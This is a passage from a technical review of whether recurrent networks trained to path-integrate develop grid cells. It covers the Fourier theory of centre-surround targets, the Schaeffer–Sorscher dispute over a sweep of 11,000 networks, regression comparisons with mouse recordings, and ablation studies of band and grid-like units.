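First suppose that the heights are equal. At zero frequency the transform is 0.0144 − 0.0576 = −0.0432. It has a second peak at 11.3 radians per metre, but its value there is only 0.0043. Power is the square of the transform, so the uniform map has about 100 times as much power as any wave at that frequency, and the theory predicts no lattice. The target also lacks a centre-surround shape, because it is zero at the centre and negative everywhere else, with its lowest value, −0.47, 23 cm from the centre.

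Now make the narrow bump four times as tall as the wide one. The zero-frequency terms become 4 × 0.0144 − 0.0576 = 0 and cancel exactly. The largest value of the transform is at

k² = 2 ln(a₂σ₂⁴ / a₁σ₁⁴) / (σ₂² − σ₁²) = 2 ln 4 / 0.0432 = 64.2,

so k is 8.0 radians per metre and the wavelength is 0.78 m. In a hexagonal lattice made of three such waves, neighbouring peaks are 2/√3 wavelengths apart, which gives a spacing of 0.91 m. The corresponding formula in Schaeffer and colleagues is for one dimension, with cubes in place of the fourth powers. Applied to this target, it would give a wavelength of 1.11 m.

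The Difference-of-Softmaxes (DoS) target produces the ratio of 4 automatically. For place cell i with its centre at c_i, it is

p_i(x) = exp(−|x − c_i|² / 2σ₁²) / Z₁(x) − exp(−|x − c_i|² / 2σ₂²) / Z₂(x),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums of the narrow and wide bumps over all place cells. If the cells cover the floor evenly, each sum is proportional to the square of the width, so Z₂ is four times Z₁. Dividing by the sums leaves the narrow bump four times as tall. Schaeffer and colleagues report that several papers describe bumps of equal height in their text while the code uses the DoS target. For a reader who tries to reproduce the networks from the text alone, this is the difference between a predicted lattice and none.

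The next table shows how the prediction depends on the ratio of heights, with the widths held at 0.12 and 0.24 m.

| Height of narrow bump / wide bump | Ring frequency (rad/m) | Wavelength (m) | Power on ring / power at zero frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.78 | no power at zero frequency |
| 8 | 5.7 | 1.11 | 1.4 |

The ring becomes stronger than the uniform map at a ratio of about 2.8. At ratios above about 13, the ring's waves are too long to fit in a 2.2 m arena. The theory allows a lattice between these values, but most of the recurrent networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained in this range did not develop one.

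When the zero-frequency terms cancel and the surround is twice as wide as the centre, the predicted spacing is 7.55σ₁. This agrees well with the 2016 simulations, in which the spacing grew by about 7.5 units for each unit of place-field width. The theory fits the main network in the 2023 paper less well. With widths of 20 and 40 cm, the formula gives waves 1.31 m long, but the idealised grids that Sorscher and colleagues built to match this network have waves of about 0.88 m (0.05 cycles per pixel on a map 50 pixels wide). Fewer than two of the predicted waves would fit across the arena, so its walls may explain some of the difference.

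The predicted spacing also depends on how the surround scale is defined. If a program applied the factor of 2 to σ₁² instead of σ₁, the surround would be 0.17 m wide, and the spacing would fall from 0.91 to 0.74 m.

### The target and the missing velocity

Given the target, the theory explains well why hexagons, squares and irregular patterns appear under different conditions. But it doesn't explain why the brain would have such a target. According to Dorrell and Whittington, nobody has observed place cells with a suppressed ring, and plain Gaussian bumps fit the recorded cells better.

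Sorscher and colleagues suggest that the ring could represent grid cells inhibiting the place cells around the animal's current position. They also say that the target is only a way to search for networks that path-integrate, and that any stable spatial code with the same correlations would produce grids. This is a fair defence of the method, but the brain would still need a code with those correlations.

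The suppressed ring may not be essential. *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (2016) also reports hexagons with plain Gaussian place cells, provided that the network received the change in their activity from one moment to the next. The same theory can explain this, because a long wave hardly changes over one step, so taking differences removes most of its power. For small steps in random directions, differencing multiplies the power of each wave by k², which moves the peak for a plain bump from zero to k = 1/σ. With σ = 0.12 m this is 8.3 radians per metre, close to the 8.0 of the DoS target. Hexagons also appeared when the output unit adapted by subtracting its own recent average. The brain might therefore suppress long waves without any centre-surround place cells, though someone would still have to find this suppression in the real circuit.

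The 2016 model raises a bigger problem for inferring path integration from hexagonal patterns. It receives place-cell activity directly and does not compute position from movements. Its output is still hexagonal, although without path integration the lattices do not share one orientation as they do in a real module. The derivation does not use velocity, recurrent connections or the order in which the animal visits places. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the existence of grid cells does not imply path integration, and cited the 2016 model as a counterexample.

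The same model shows how a match with biology can come from the simulated arena. In a version with 50 output units, the spacings fell into two groups with a ratio of about 1.4, close to the ratio between real modules. Sorscher and colleagues found similar ratios in their simulations and traced them to the square arena with joined edges. Only certain waves fit in such an arena, and the lowest frequencies are in the proportions 1, 1.41, 2, 2.24 and 2.83. They concluded that this effect was unlikely to explain the modules in the brain.

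The theory also does not explain how a trained network updates its position, which Sorscher and colleagues studied separately in 2023. They arranged the 4,096 units of their recurrent network on a 64 × 64 sheet, placing units with similarly shifted maps next to each other. The activity on this sheet formed a hexagonal pattern of bumps, much as in Burak and Fiete's circuit, and the average outgoing connections had a centre-surround profile. But the connections of the three units they plotted had no discernible structure. The network also lacked the separate groups of units, with connections shifted north, south, east and west, that a hand-built circuit would have. Only the combined input from all active units pushed the bumps in the right direction when the simulated animal moved.

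## Eleven thousand networks and the dispute over what they show

The theory behind centre-surround targets describes an idealised problem that leaves out the recurrent network. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, using different settings, to find out how often grids appear. Most learned the task, but few developed even one grid-like unit. The group behind the theory replied that grids had appeared where the theory said they would. After further papers, the two sides turned out to agree about many of the simulations, but they still disagree about how easily the grids disappear when the settings change and whether the target that produces them is biologically plausible.

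### What the sweep varied

A hyperparameter is a setting the programmer chooses before training, such as the type of network or the size of each training step. Schaeffer and colleagues used four recurrent architectures: the simple recurrent network, the LSTM, and two gated designs of intermediate complexity. They combined these with four activation functions and three optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights). They also varied dropout, the penalty on large weights, the initial weights and the seed. For targets made of bumps, they varied the bumps' width, the number of bumps per readout unit, and whether all readout units had the same bump width. For centre-surround targets, which have a narrow and a wide bump, they also varied the two bumps' relative widths and heights.

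Trying every combination of settings would have taken too much computing, so the researchers stayed close to those used in earlier papers and searched most thoroughly around the ones that had produced grids. They also applied the lenient rule described earlier, which counts a network as having grids if a single unit has a grid score above 0.8. These choices make grids easier to find, which makes a low count more convincing.

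The overall share of networks with grids still means little by itself, because it depends on how many runs went to each target. Suppose that half of all networks with DoS targets developed grids and no other networks did. The overall share would be 10% if a fifth of the runs used DoS targets, and 50% if all of them did. The share for each target doesn't depend on how the runs were divided.

### Results by readout target

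Most networks learned to path-integrate regardless of their target, but whether they developed grids depended heavily on it. The table includes the Difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) target, which subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one without the normalisation that the DoS target uses.

| Readout target | Required output | Lattices found |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | x and y coordinates | None |
| Polar | Distance and angle | None |
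| Gaussian | Bumps without a surround | None, though some units had high grid scores |
| DoG, equal heights | Narrow bump minus an equally tall wide one | None |
| DoG, other heights | The same with adjusted heights | Very rare |
| DoS | Narrow bump minus wide one, each normalised | Yes, at suitable widths |

The high-scoring units in the Gaussian networks were false positives of the kind already described, with triangular symmetry but no lattice.

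The Cartesian result is compatible with Cueva and Wei's finding of lattices in networks that output coordinates. Those lattices were often rectangular and required noise and a penalty on activity, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't list either among the settings they varied. The sweep shows only that coordinate targets don't produce hexagons under ordinary training, not that they never produce any lattice.

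Even so, thousands of networks tracked position accurately without grids, so the task cannot be what makes grids appear. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude more generally that different training objectives can produce the same units, so finding grid-like units in a network doesn't reveal the brain's objective. They also conclude that one objective can have many solutions, so a network trained on the brain's true objective might still develop units unlike the brain's.

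Schaeffer and colleagues expect some things to carry over from networks to brains. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photos, for example, will need some internal representation of round red objects. But that representation can be spread over a large number of units in many ways. It is therefore safer to predict what the whole population represents than what one unit responds to, unless the task or some other constraint leaves very little freedom. The sweep shows that path integration leaves a lot. They think it highly improbable that such networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells if neuroscientists had not already found them.

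### The target in the text and the target in the code

In three papers that Sorscher and various collaborators wrote between 2019 and 2021, the target described in the text differs from the one in the code. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height DoG target in the text, they got no grids, even with non-negative activations and across many widths, as the Fourier analysis predicts.

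Sorscher and colleagues later corrected the description in the methods section of their 2023 *Neuron* article. They give the formula for the DoS target and explain that its normalisation differs from that of a difference of Gaussians.

Next, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the two widths at their best values and varied the heights. No network developed a lattice outside the range in which the theory allows one. Inside this range, most networks had grid scores no better than those of smoothed random maps with the negative values set to zero. The researchers then searched the range more densely, matching the overall size of the bumps to the DoS target. In one run out of 1,086, the distribution of grid scores was better than in the DoS networks. The narrow bump in this run was 3.57 times as tall as the wide one. Two other runs with the same settings but different seeds had poor grid scores.

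For widths of 0.12 and 0.24 m, a height ratio of 3.57 easily meets the theory's condition, because the formula for the target's Fourier transform gives the strongest waves about 14 times the power of the uniform map. All three runs shared this target, so the theory predicts grids in all of them, but only one run produced them. A researcher who had trained only that seed would have reported that this ratio produces grids.

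The comparison used the scores of all the units, so the successful run wasn't the result of one lucky unit. But one success in 1,086 runs is too little evidence that 3.57 is special. It is safer to conclude that meeting the Fourier condition does not guarantee grids in a recurrent network, and that one network per setting is too few to tell whether a setting works.

### Spacing, modules and varied place cells

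The DoS networks lacked multiple modules, one of the most useful properties of real grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues trained three networks at each of many target widths and measured the spacing of the lattices. In almost every run the spacings had a single peak, so the network had learned only one module. Another group independently reported the same result at about the same time. A wider target gave a wider spacing, as the theory predicts, so the programmer sets the spacing by choosing the width.

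Schaeffer and colleagues also pooled the networks with different target widths, treated them as stand-ins for modules, and calculated the ratios between neighbouring spacings. These ratios were closer to 1 than to the roughly 1.4 found in animals. This test is less informative than the finding of a single module because, if spacing is proportional to target width, the ratio between two networks mostly reflects the widths the programmer picked. Widths of 12 and 13 cm would give a ratio of 1.08, and widths of 12 and 16.8 cm would give 1.4.

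In another experiment, they made the simulated place cells more varied. Real place cells differ in the size of their firing fields, and many have more than one field. Starting with the settings that had produced grids best, the researchers gave each readout unit one field plus a random number of extra ones, three on average. They drew the field widths uniformly from 6 cm to 1 m and the surround scales from 1.25 to 4.5. The networks still tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

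Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the theory's requirement that the similarity of the target activity at two positions depend only on the displacement between them. But fields of varied widths can still meet this requirement on average if wide and narrow ones are scattered evenly over the floor. A simpler explanation is that most of the new fields were too wide for their strongest waves to fit in the arena. With a surround twice as wide as the centre, the strongest wave is about 6.5 times as long as the centre is wide, so it fits in the 2.2 m arena only if the centre is narrower than about 34 cm. About 70% of the widths in this experiment were larger than that.

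The average width was 53 cm, more than four times the 12 cm that had worked best, and the number of fields and the surround scale changed at the same time. The experiment therefore shows that grids disappear after a large change toward realistic place cells. It does not show how much variety is possible before they disappear, which could be tested by widening the range of field sizes in small steps.

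### The reply from Sorscher and colleagues

Most of this is compatible with Sorscher and colleagues' theory, which predicts hexagons only when fairly narrow centre-surround targets are combined with non-negative activations. Cartesian, polar and plain Gaussian targets do not meet these conditions, so the lack of hexagons in networks trained on them is not evidence against the theory. Dorrell and Whittington mention a later paper from another group that supports the result for centre-surround targets, so the result does not depend on one laboratory's code.

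The dispute is partly about how prominently the papers stated these conditions. The first page of the Neuron article has an "In brief" box that lists non-negative firing rates and centre-surround outputs as essential. The Highlights on the same page mention only path integration and non-negative firing, and the summary refers to "simple biologically plausible constraints" without naming them. Someone who read only the Highlights would expect path integration and non-negative firing to be enough, but the sweep shows that they are not.

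Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) complain about this in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, and point out that the Neuron article appeared after their critique. The complaint about the Highlights is fair. The one about timing is weaker, because the journal dates the article's revision to May 2022 and the critique first appeared as a preprint that August.

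Some readers outside the dispute saw a contribution in the Neuron article that its critics did not. In *NeuroAI*, a commentary in Current Biology, Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023) wrote that the article had identified the precise implementation choices that lead to hexagonal maps and so clarified the results of earlier models. They also noted that the model learns only a single grid scale.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues responded to the sweep in November 2022, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. This account of their reply comes from the 2023 rejoinder by the critics, Schaeffer and colleagues. According to the rejoinder, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues took the original critique to suggest that "prior work involved non-transparent fine-tuning". They also argued that the theory already accounted for the sweep's results, that Gaussian targets can produce lattices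 with the right settings, and that DoS targets produce grids reliably over a range of widths.

Schaeffer and colleagues answered that they mainly objected to earlier researchers picking an improbable target because it produces grids, then presenting the grids as a natural result of learning to path-integrate. They said their critique was not about fine-tuning. The objection to the choice of target is the central argument of the 2022 paper, but the paper also lists sensitivity to hyperparameters and seeds among its main findings, so it was reasonable for the reply to address that sensitivity.

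### Gaussian targets and dropout

Plain Gaussian targets are easier to defend as a model of place cells, so it matters whether they produce lattices. The code released with the reply produced lattices from Gaussian targets, though they were square. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code replaced the simple recurrent network of the earlier papers with an LSTM followed by a linear layer with 50% dropout, as in Banino's network. The lattices were in the linear layer, and the LSTM's own units had none.

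They then changed the settings one at a time. Reducing or removing dropout eliminated the lattices, as did lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) and replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent. The networks still tracked position well. Schaeffer and colleagues report in the text that none of the settings that favour lattices improved accuracy, although one caption appears to contradict this for the learning rate.

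Dropout's role fits the earlier point that training can favour particular maps in a linear layer only through something that treats the layer's units individually. Adam may contribute too, because unlike plain gradient descent, it scales the training step separately for each weight. If so, the square maps depend on how training treats single units as well as on the information the layer has to pass on. This is a guess, since nobody in the exchange tested it directly.

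Schaeffer and colleagues also went back to simple recurrent networks and trained them on Gaussian targets with 19 widths from 5 to 50 cm. They looked for hexagonal lattices in networks with non-negative activations and square lattices in networks with tanh activations. For comparison, they scored random maps with many degrees of smoothing and networks trained on a DoS target. The Gaussian networks scored lower than nearly all the sets of random maps. Using many degrees of smoothing is a stronger test than using a single noise baseline because the result doesn't depend on one choice of cutoff.

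A separate group had reached a similar result in 2022, in the paper on conformal isometry. The group's networks had Gaussian targets and developed lattices only when training included an extra term about distances. Together, these experiments make it very unlikely that Gaussian targets are enough to produce lattices in the standard recurrent network. Gaussian targets can still produce lattices when combined with other constraints, as they do in the released code.

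### Square lattices and target width

According to the theory, non-negative activations should favour hexagons over squares. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with the DoS settings that had worked best, training three networks with tanh and three with non-negative activations. Non-negativity raised the hexagonal grid scores, as expected, but it raised a similar score for square symmetry even more. Maps of the high-scoring units confirmed that the same networks contained both hexagonal and square lattices. Insufficient training can't explain the squares, since these networks trained 20 times as long as those in the Neuron article.

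This contradicts a strong reading of the theory, on which non-negativity turns all the maps into hexagons. In places, Sorscher and colleagues make the weaker claim that other maps are possible but not optimal. Some square maps are therefore less of a problem for the theory than the larger rise in the square score, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

Schaeffer and colleagues list several of the theory's simplifications that could be responsible. The theory treats each unit's activity as a fixed function of position, whereas a recurrent network that receives velocities has to learn to keep its activity tied to position. It also assumes that the maps of different units do not overlap, in the sense that multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the results gives zero. Trained networks, like real grid modules, contain many units with nearly the same lattice and shift, so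 their maps overlap heavily.

The two sides also tested different ranges of target width. The original sweep varied the width of the narrow bump between 8 and 20 cm, and modest changes within that range could make the grids disappear. The reply reported that grids were robust, but showed results only for widths from 11 to 13 cm. It also used networks with 4,096 hidden units, compared with 1,024 in the sweep. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore repeated their sweep with 4,096 units and again found that the grids were sensitive to width.

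These results are easy to reconcile. The reply's range is within about 8% of 12 cm, while the sweep's runs from a third below 12 cm to two thirds above it. Grids can be stable across the narrow range and still disappear elsewhere in the wide one. Some failures at the upper end would be unsurprising, because a width of 20 cm gives a predicted spacing of about 1.5 m, and few peaks that far apart fit in a 2.2 m arena. Failures at the lower end would be harder to explain this way, because many more peaks fit.

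The main network in the Neuron article has very regular hexagons, even though its settings include a width of 20 cm, well outside the range in the reply. The code may define the widths differently from the text, as it did with the heights in the earlier papers. Until someone settles this, readers cannot tell from the published numbers how close the main network was to the edge of the working range.

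### Fine-tuning and an unobserved target

Dorrell and Whittington, who reviewed the whole chain of rebuttals in 2026, think the fine-tuning argument is interesting but "clearly not fatal". If grids appear only with particular parameters, the brain could use those parameters. This seems right as a defence of the mechanism, since evolution and development adjust many properties of neurons, so an animal could have a mechanism that works only in a narrow range.

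Fine-tuning does weaken a different inference, that path integration favours grids because they appeared in a trained network. Suppose a researcher tries twenty settings, gets grids with one, and publishes only that one. The grids are real, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nineteen will overestimate how strongly the task leads to them. The same is true if the researcher reports only the random seeds that produced grids. Publishing the failed runs would fix this without changing the model.

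Dorrell and Whittington consider the centre-surround target the "more existential threat". The theory needs this target, but nobody has observed it in real place cells, and many targets that are more realistic don't produce grids in this type of model. They accept that the link between place cells and grids could be an interesting prediction, but there is currently no evidence for it. Their ranking of the two problems is convincing, because a careful choice of settings can make a fragile mechanism work but can't supply a signal that the brain lacks.

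Much of the sweep of 11,000 networks measured how often grids appear, which matters less if the brain can adjust its own settings. The comparison between training targets matters more, because it shows that whether grids appear depends on an assumption that experimenters can check in animals.

### A close match to mouse recordings

The strongest evidence that these networks resemble the brain seemed to come from neural recordings. *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues, 2021) used the rate maps of 620 cells from 12 mice foraging in an open arena. Most cells in the medial entorhinal cortex are neither grid cells nor any other well-known type, and the researchers wanted to know whether trained networks could account for these cells as well.

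Their method was linear regression. For each recorded cell, they looked for a weighted sum of the network's unit maps that came as close as possible to the cell's own map:

predicted map(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x).

Here rᵢ(x) is the activity of unit i at position x. A penalty discouraged extreme weights, and the researchers chose its strength separately for each cell. They fitted the weights on a random 20% of the position bins, then correlated the predicted map with the real one on the other 80%.

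To set a ceiling for the models, Nayebi and colleagues predicted one mouse's cells from those of other mice in the same way. When they matched each cell with the single most similar cell in another animal, the median correlation was about 0.5. When they used weighted sums of cells instead, it was above 0.8, and it was no lower for the irregular cells than for the grid cells. The irregular cells therefore respond reliably enough that a model could try to explain their activity.

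The best network had gates, non-negative activations and place-cell targets, and it came close to 100% of the ceiling. A simpler model, designed around grid cells, predicted grid cells reasonably well but most other cells poorly. Untrained networks did worse than the best trained ones. The best network also did best in novel conditions, including recordings of 2,861 cells from eight mice on a 4 m track. Its distribution of grid scores, a measure that involved no fitting, was also the closest to that of the mice.

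Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled that networks of this type predict the recordings almost as well as another mouse does, even though they have an unrealistic target, contain few grid cells and learn only one module. They couldn't investigate the original regressions because the analysis code was not public, but they suggested that the networks with the best scores might simply contain a greater variety of maps for the regression to combine.

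### Counting the dimensions of a network's maps

The participation ratio is a way to measure this variety. The first step is to find the principal components of a network's rate maps, the independent patterns from which all its maps can be built, and the variance λ along each one. The participation ratio is then

PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ².

Suppose three components have variances of 4, 1 and 1. The sum is 6 and the sum of the squares is 18, so the ratio is 6²/18 = 2. If the variances were 2, 2 and 2, the ratio would be 6²/12 = 3, and if all the variance were in one component, it would be 1. The ratio counts the components but gives little weight to weak ones.

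An ideal grid module has a low participation ratio. Each map is a sum of three waves, and shifting a wave only changes the mixture of its sine and cosine, so all the maps are combinations of the same six patterns, plus a constant. If the shifts are spread evenly, the six patterns have equal variance and the ratio is 6, whether the module has 50 units or 4,000. Three such modules with equal variance would have a ratio of 18. A regression on perfect grid cells therefore has few patterns to work with, however many units there are.

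This probably explains a result in the Neuron article, where Sorscher and colleagues compared their trained network with 778 cells recorded from rats. A population of perfect grid maps with several spacings predicted those cells much less well than either the trained network or the cells of another animal did. In the trained network, the six patterns of the main lattice accounted for 52% of the variance in activity. The other units, many of them irregular, provided the rest, along with the additional shapes that the regression needed.

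To test their conjecture, Schaeffer and colleagues trained five architectures with DoS targets and non-negative activations, using five seeds for each. They averaged each architecture's participation ratio over its seeds and compared it with the score that Nayebi's team had published. Architectures with higher ratios had higher scores. The researchers warned that this was not yet strong evidence, and they were right, because the comparison has only five points and the architectures differ in other ways too.

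Their 2022 paper predicted that the same relationship would appear in other senses and species. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that two independent groups had found it, one comparing image-recognition networks with the visual cortex of macaques and the other comparing audio networks with human brain scans. In both, as in the mouse data, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the participation ratio. They also cite a study in which regression was poor at identifying the correct network among the candidates. Part of the explanation, from a theoretical paper they describe, is that a network can score well if its components have suitable variances relative to those of the recordings, even when the two systems work in different ways.

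A high participation ratio cannot be the whole explanation, because the maps also have to be about as smooth as the recorded ones. If each unit had an independent random value in every position bin, the ratio would be very high, but weights fitted on a random 20% of the bins would be useless for predicting the other 80%. Smoothness helps a great deal in this test because the fitted and tested bins are mixed together. For a bin away from the walls, the chance that at least one of its eight neighbours was used for fitting is 83%.

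The matched random maps in the Neuron article had both properties, which helps to explain why they predicted the rat data about as well as the trained networks did. This is more direct evidence than the results from the five architectures, because the random maps involve no task, recurrent connections or grid cells. The regression can still rule out some models, since the simpler model and the untrained networks failed it. But once a model's maps have the right correlations, a high score gives no further reason to think its individual units correspond to cells in the brain.

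Nayebi (2025) still presented the regression result as a success in a talk also titled *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*. In the slides, Nayebi describes the match as "close to perfect neural predictivity" and adds that the field needs more complex environments. Using such environments would be a useful next step for both sides, because it is much harder to reproduce an animal's responses to landmarks, rewards and unfamiliar rooms with random maps that match only its behaviour in an open arena.

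## Ablation of grid-like units in networks that path-integrate

To test whether trained networks need their grid-like units, several groups have removed or silenced these units and measured how much performance dropped. A high grid score or a good match to brain recordings doesn't show whether a network needs a unit. In the most detailed of these experiments, removing units with striped maps reduced performance far more than removing units with hexagonal ones.

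### Stripes in a network with three environments

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, started from the network of Sorscher and colleagues, with its 4,096 non-negative recurrent units and centre-surround target. They trained it in three environments at once, each a 2.2 m square with its own random arrangement of the 512 simulated place cells. This imitates remapping, in which real place cells change their firing locations when an animal enters a different enclosure. The network learned to track position in all three, but not in a fourth arrangement it had not been trained on.

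Schøyen and colleagues then sorted the units without deciding in advance which patterns to look for. They first set aside 954 units that were silent everywhere and 11 that were unusually active. They rotated each remaining rate map through a full circle in 360 steps, correlated each rotated copy with the original, and used a clustering program to group units whose correlations changed in similar ways. This produced 18 clusters. Three contained band cells, and the stripes in each of these ran at about 60 degrees to those in the other two. The researchers merged the three by hand into a group of 604 "toroidal cells", so named because their joint activity traces a torus.

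Only 56 of the 604 units with the highest grid scores were also among the 604 toroidal units. Two random lists of this length, drawn from all 4,096 units, would share about 89 (604 × 604 / 4,096), or 116 if silent units could not make either list. Part of this gap arises because the usual grid score is negative for ideal stripes. The low overlap therefore mostly confirms that the toroidal units are striped, and leaves open what each group does for the network.

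### What a torus in population activity means

The activations of n units at one moment give the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. As the animal moves over a long run, this point traces out a shape. In an ideal grid module, moving one lattice spacing along either of two different lattice directions returns every unit to its earlier activation, so the shape closes on itself in both directions. Closing a sheet in one direction makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Yao and Yoon (2025), in *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces*, describe the activity of real grid cells as lying near a torus regardless of the environment.

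Three groups of band cells with stripes 60 degrees apart trace a torus without any hexagonal units. If one group's stripes run north–south and repeat every 80 cm, its state is a position on a ring. A step of 20 cm east moves that state a quarter of the way round, and a step north leaves it unchanged. If a second group has the same stripes turned by 60 degrees, the same step east moves its state an eighth of the way round a different ring. The two states can occur in any combination, so together they form a torus. A third group, with stripes turned by 120 degrees, adds no new dimension because its state can be calculated from the other two.

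To detect the torus, Schøyen and colleagues treated each bin of the rate maps as one point, whose coordinates were the average activations of the toroidal units in that bin. They reduced these points to six principal components, enough to describe three waves. After dropping isolated points, they applied persistent homology, a method for finding holes in a cloud of points. It grows a ball around every point. A loop appears when the balls join around a gap and disappears when they fill it. Loops that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the shape, while short-lived ones are usually noise. A torus has two lasting loops and one enclosed cavity, whereas a simple ring has one loop and no cavity.

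The toroidal units passed this test in all three environments. Their patterns also kept nearly the same orientation, with average rotations of less than 2 degrees between environments, and mostly shifted together or stayed in place. The 604 units with the highest grid scores traced no simple shape. Ideal grid cells with a shared lattice would trace a torus, so this group probably mixes units with clear lattices and many with poorer ones. The researchers chose 604 units to match the number of toroidal units and applied no minimum score.

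### Removing toroidal units and grid-like units

Schøyen and colleagues removed a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero, including those for velocity. Since the units have no bias term, this fixes the activation at zero. They removed units in increments of ten, up to 360, and measured the position error at the 20th time step, the last one the network had trained on. They repeated each experiment 30 times with different random choices of units.

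Removing units from the high-scoring list increased the error about as much as removing units at random. Removing toroidal units increased it much faster. With 50 of them gone, the torus remained, but one of its holes was less distinct. With 200 gone, a third of the toroidal group but less than 5% of the network, the torus had broken down and the network had lost nearly all its ability to path-integrate.

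The comparison with random removal is imperfect because Schøyen and colleagues drew the random units from all 4,096, so about 47 of every 200 were already silent. A random 200 would also include about 29 toroidal units, compared with about 19 in 200 units from the high-scoring list. Similar damage in the two conditions therefore doesn't mean that a grid-like unit matters exactly as little as an average active unit. A better control would draw only from active units that are on neither the high-scoring nor the toroidal list. These problems less easily explain the much larger effect of removing toroidal units.

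The breakdown of the torus is weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy. If the researchers recomputed the rate maps after removing units, as seems likely, losing track of position would itself have blurred the maps and destroyed the torus, whatever mechanism the network had used before. It is also unclear how general the result is, because the 30 repetitions removed different units from the same trained network. When the researchers trained a network in ten environments, they found only faint patterns and no simple shape.

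Removing two small clusters of border-like units also affected accuracy considerably. Schøyen and colleagues did not study these clusters further because they contained so few units, but suggest that such units might correct errors at the walls or stabilise the network in general.

### A pathway from band cells to grid cells

In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cut the connections between groups of units to study what each group does. They found that velocity information goes first to the band cells. The band and grid cells then integrate it together, and the grid cells output the location.

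Dorrell and Whittington explain that stripes are useful here because a band cell's activity depends on movement in one direction only, so the network can split a two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones. Each group of band cells works as a ring attractor, a continuous attractor network whose stable states form a ring, and velocity moves the activity around the ring. The centre-surround target then favours hexagons, which units can form by adding up three sets of stripes. These hexagonal units would track the animal's position accurately even if they played no part in the integration.

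Both experiments indicate that band cells are central to path integration, contrary to the usual view of grid cells as the main integrator. In Chu's pathway, grid cells take part in the integration and provide the output, so losing them should matter. In Schøyen's network, however, removing many of them did no more harm than removing random units. Still, when Schøyen and colleagues removed 100 grid-like units, the error stayed almost flat over the 20 time steps. This fits an output role, because damage to the readout should make every estimate somewhat worse from the start, whereas damage to the integrator should make errors accumulate.

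The different methods may account for the rest. Cutting every connection from grid cells to the output removes all their direct influence on it, whereas removing up to 360 of 604 high-scoring units leaves at least 244 in place. In Schøyen's network, the band cells also have their own connections to the output. Dorrell and Whittington go slightly too far when they write that such networks can path-integrate without the grid cells, because Schøyen and colleagues never removed all of them.

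### Silencing grid-like units in other networks

Nayebi and colleagues had already run a similar test in 2021 on the two networks that best predicted their mouse recordings. They removed all units with a grid score above 0.3, which made up 21–24% of a layer, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of units with irregular maps. They did the same for border cells, then repeated both tests with stricter cutoffs. Accuracy fell by at most 1–4% in any of these tests. At strict cutoffs, removing grid-like units reduced accuracy no more than removing irregular ones. At the lowest cutoffs, it reduced accuracy slightly more in one architecture and slightly less in the other.

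This is only weak evidence against a special role for grid-like units, because hardly any of the removals had much effect. A stricter cutoff also removes fewer units, which makes a difference even harder to detect. Comparing these results with Schøyen's shows that the number of units removed is a poor guide to the damage. Schøyen's network nearly failed after losing 200 well-chosen units out of 4,096, while the networks here barely changed after losing almost a quarter of a layer.

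Banino and colleagues reported a larger effect in 2018, but on a different ability, returning to a goal. They built their path-integrating network into an agent that had to find a hidden goal and then return to it repeatedly. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it stored the activity of the linear layer and used this "goal grid code" to find its way back. The agent averaged 126.1 points per episode when the most grid-like units in the stored code were silenced, compared with 152.5 when the silenced units were not grid-like. At ten points per visit, that is about 12.6 visits to the goal instead of 15.3.

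The agent was certainly using the stored code. When the researchers replaced it with the code for another place, the agent went straight there and circled, though the goal was absent. But silencing units in the stored code removes part of a remembered destination, which does not test path integration. The comparison also does not show that hexagonal maps matter, since the layer includes head-direction units, whose activity carries little information about where the goal is. Silencing grid-like units may have done more harm because they carry more information about location. Silencing equally informative units with irregular maps as a control would settle this. That control would be especially useful here because the grid scores in Banino's original network were no better than those of smoothed noise.

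### Redundancy, abnormal activity and the choice of test

A small effect from ablation can be misleading when units are redundant. If two groups of units hold identical copies of a position estimate, removing either group alone has no effect, but removing both severely impairs performance. To a lesser degree, the same happens when a network averages over many noisy units. With 604 equally good units whose errors are independent, losing 200 increases the error of the average by only 22%. Removing groups together as well as separately can expose this redundancy, but it can miss redundancy that involves units nobody thought to group.

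A large drop in performance after ablation is also ambiguous, because ablation can push the remaining units into states that never occur in the intact network. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained agents to stop at a reward zone on a track. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the agents had to integrate their speed to find it. Multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1, a change that targeted no particular function, cut the rewards to 12.8% and drove activity far outside its usual range.

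In their main experiments, Hawes and Nolan held one principal component of the network's activity at a fixed value and checked that the units stayed within their normal range of activity. The sixth component accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but fixing it reduced performance on trials without a cue by 93%. A similar check on activity would strengthen Schøyen's result. If the toroidal units are more active than the others, or have stronger connections, removing 200 of them takes away more of the input that sustains the network's activity. Comparing this with the removal of units matched for average activity would help separate this effect from the loss of position information.

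Hawes and Nolan also found that a unit's contribution to the main components of the network's activity did not reliably indicate its influence on behaviour. They could shift the agent's stopping place by manipulating fewer than 2% of the units when they chose units by their effect on behaviour, but they needed more when they chose them by their contribution to the main components.
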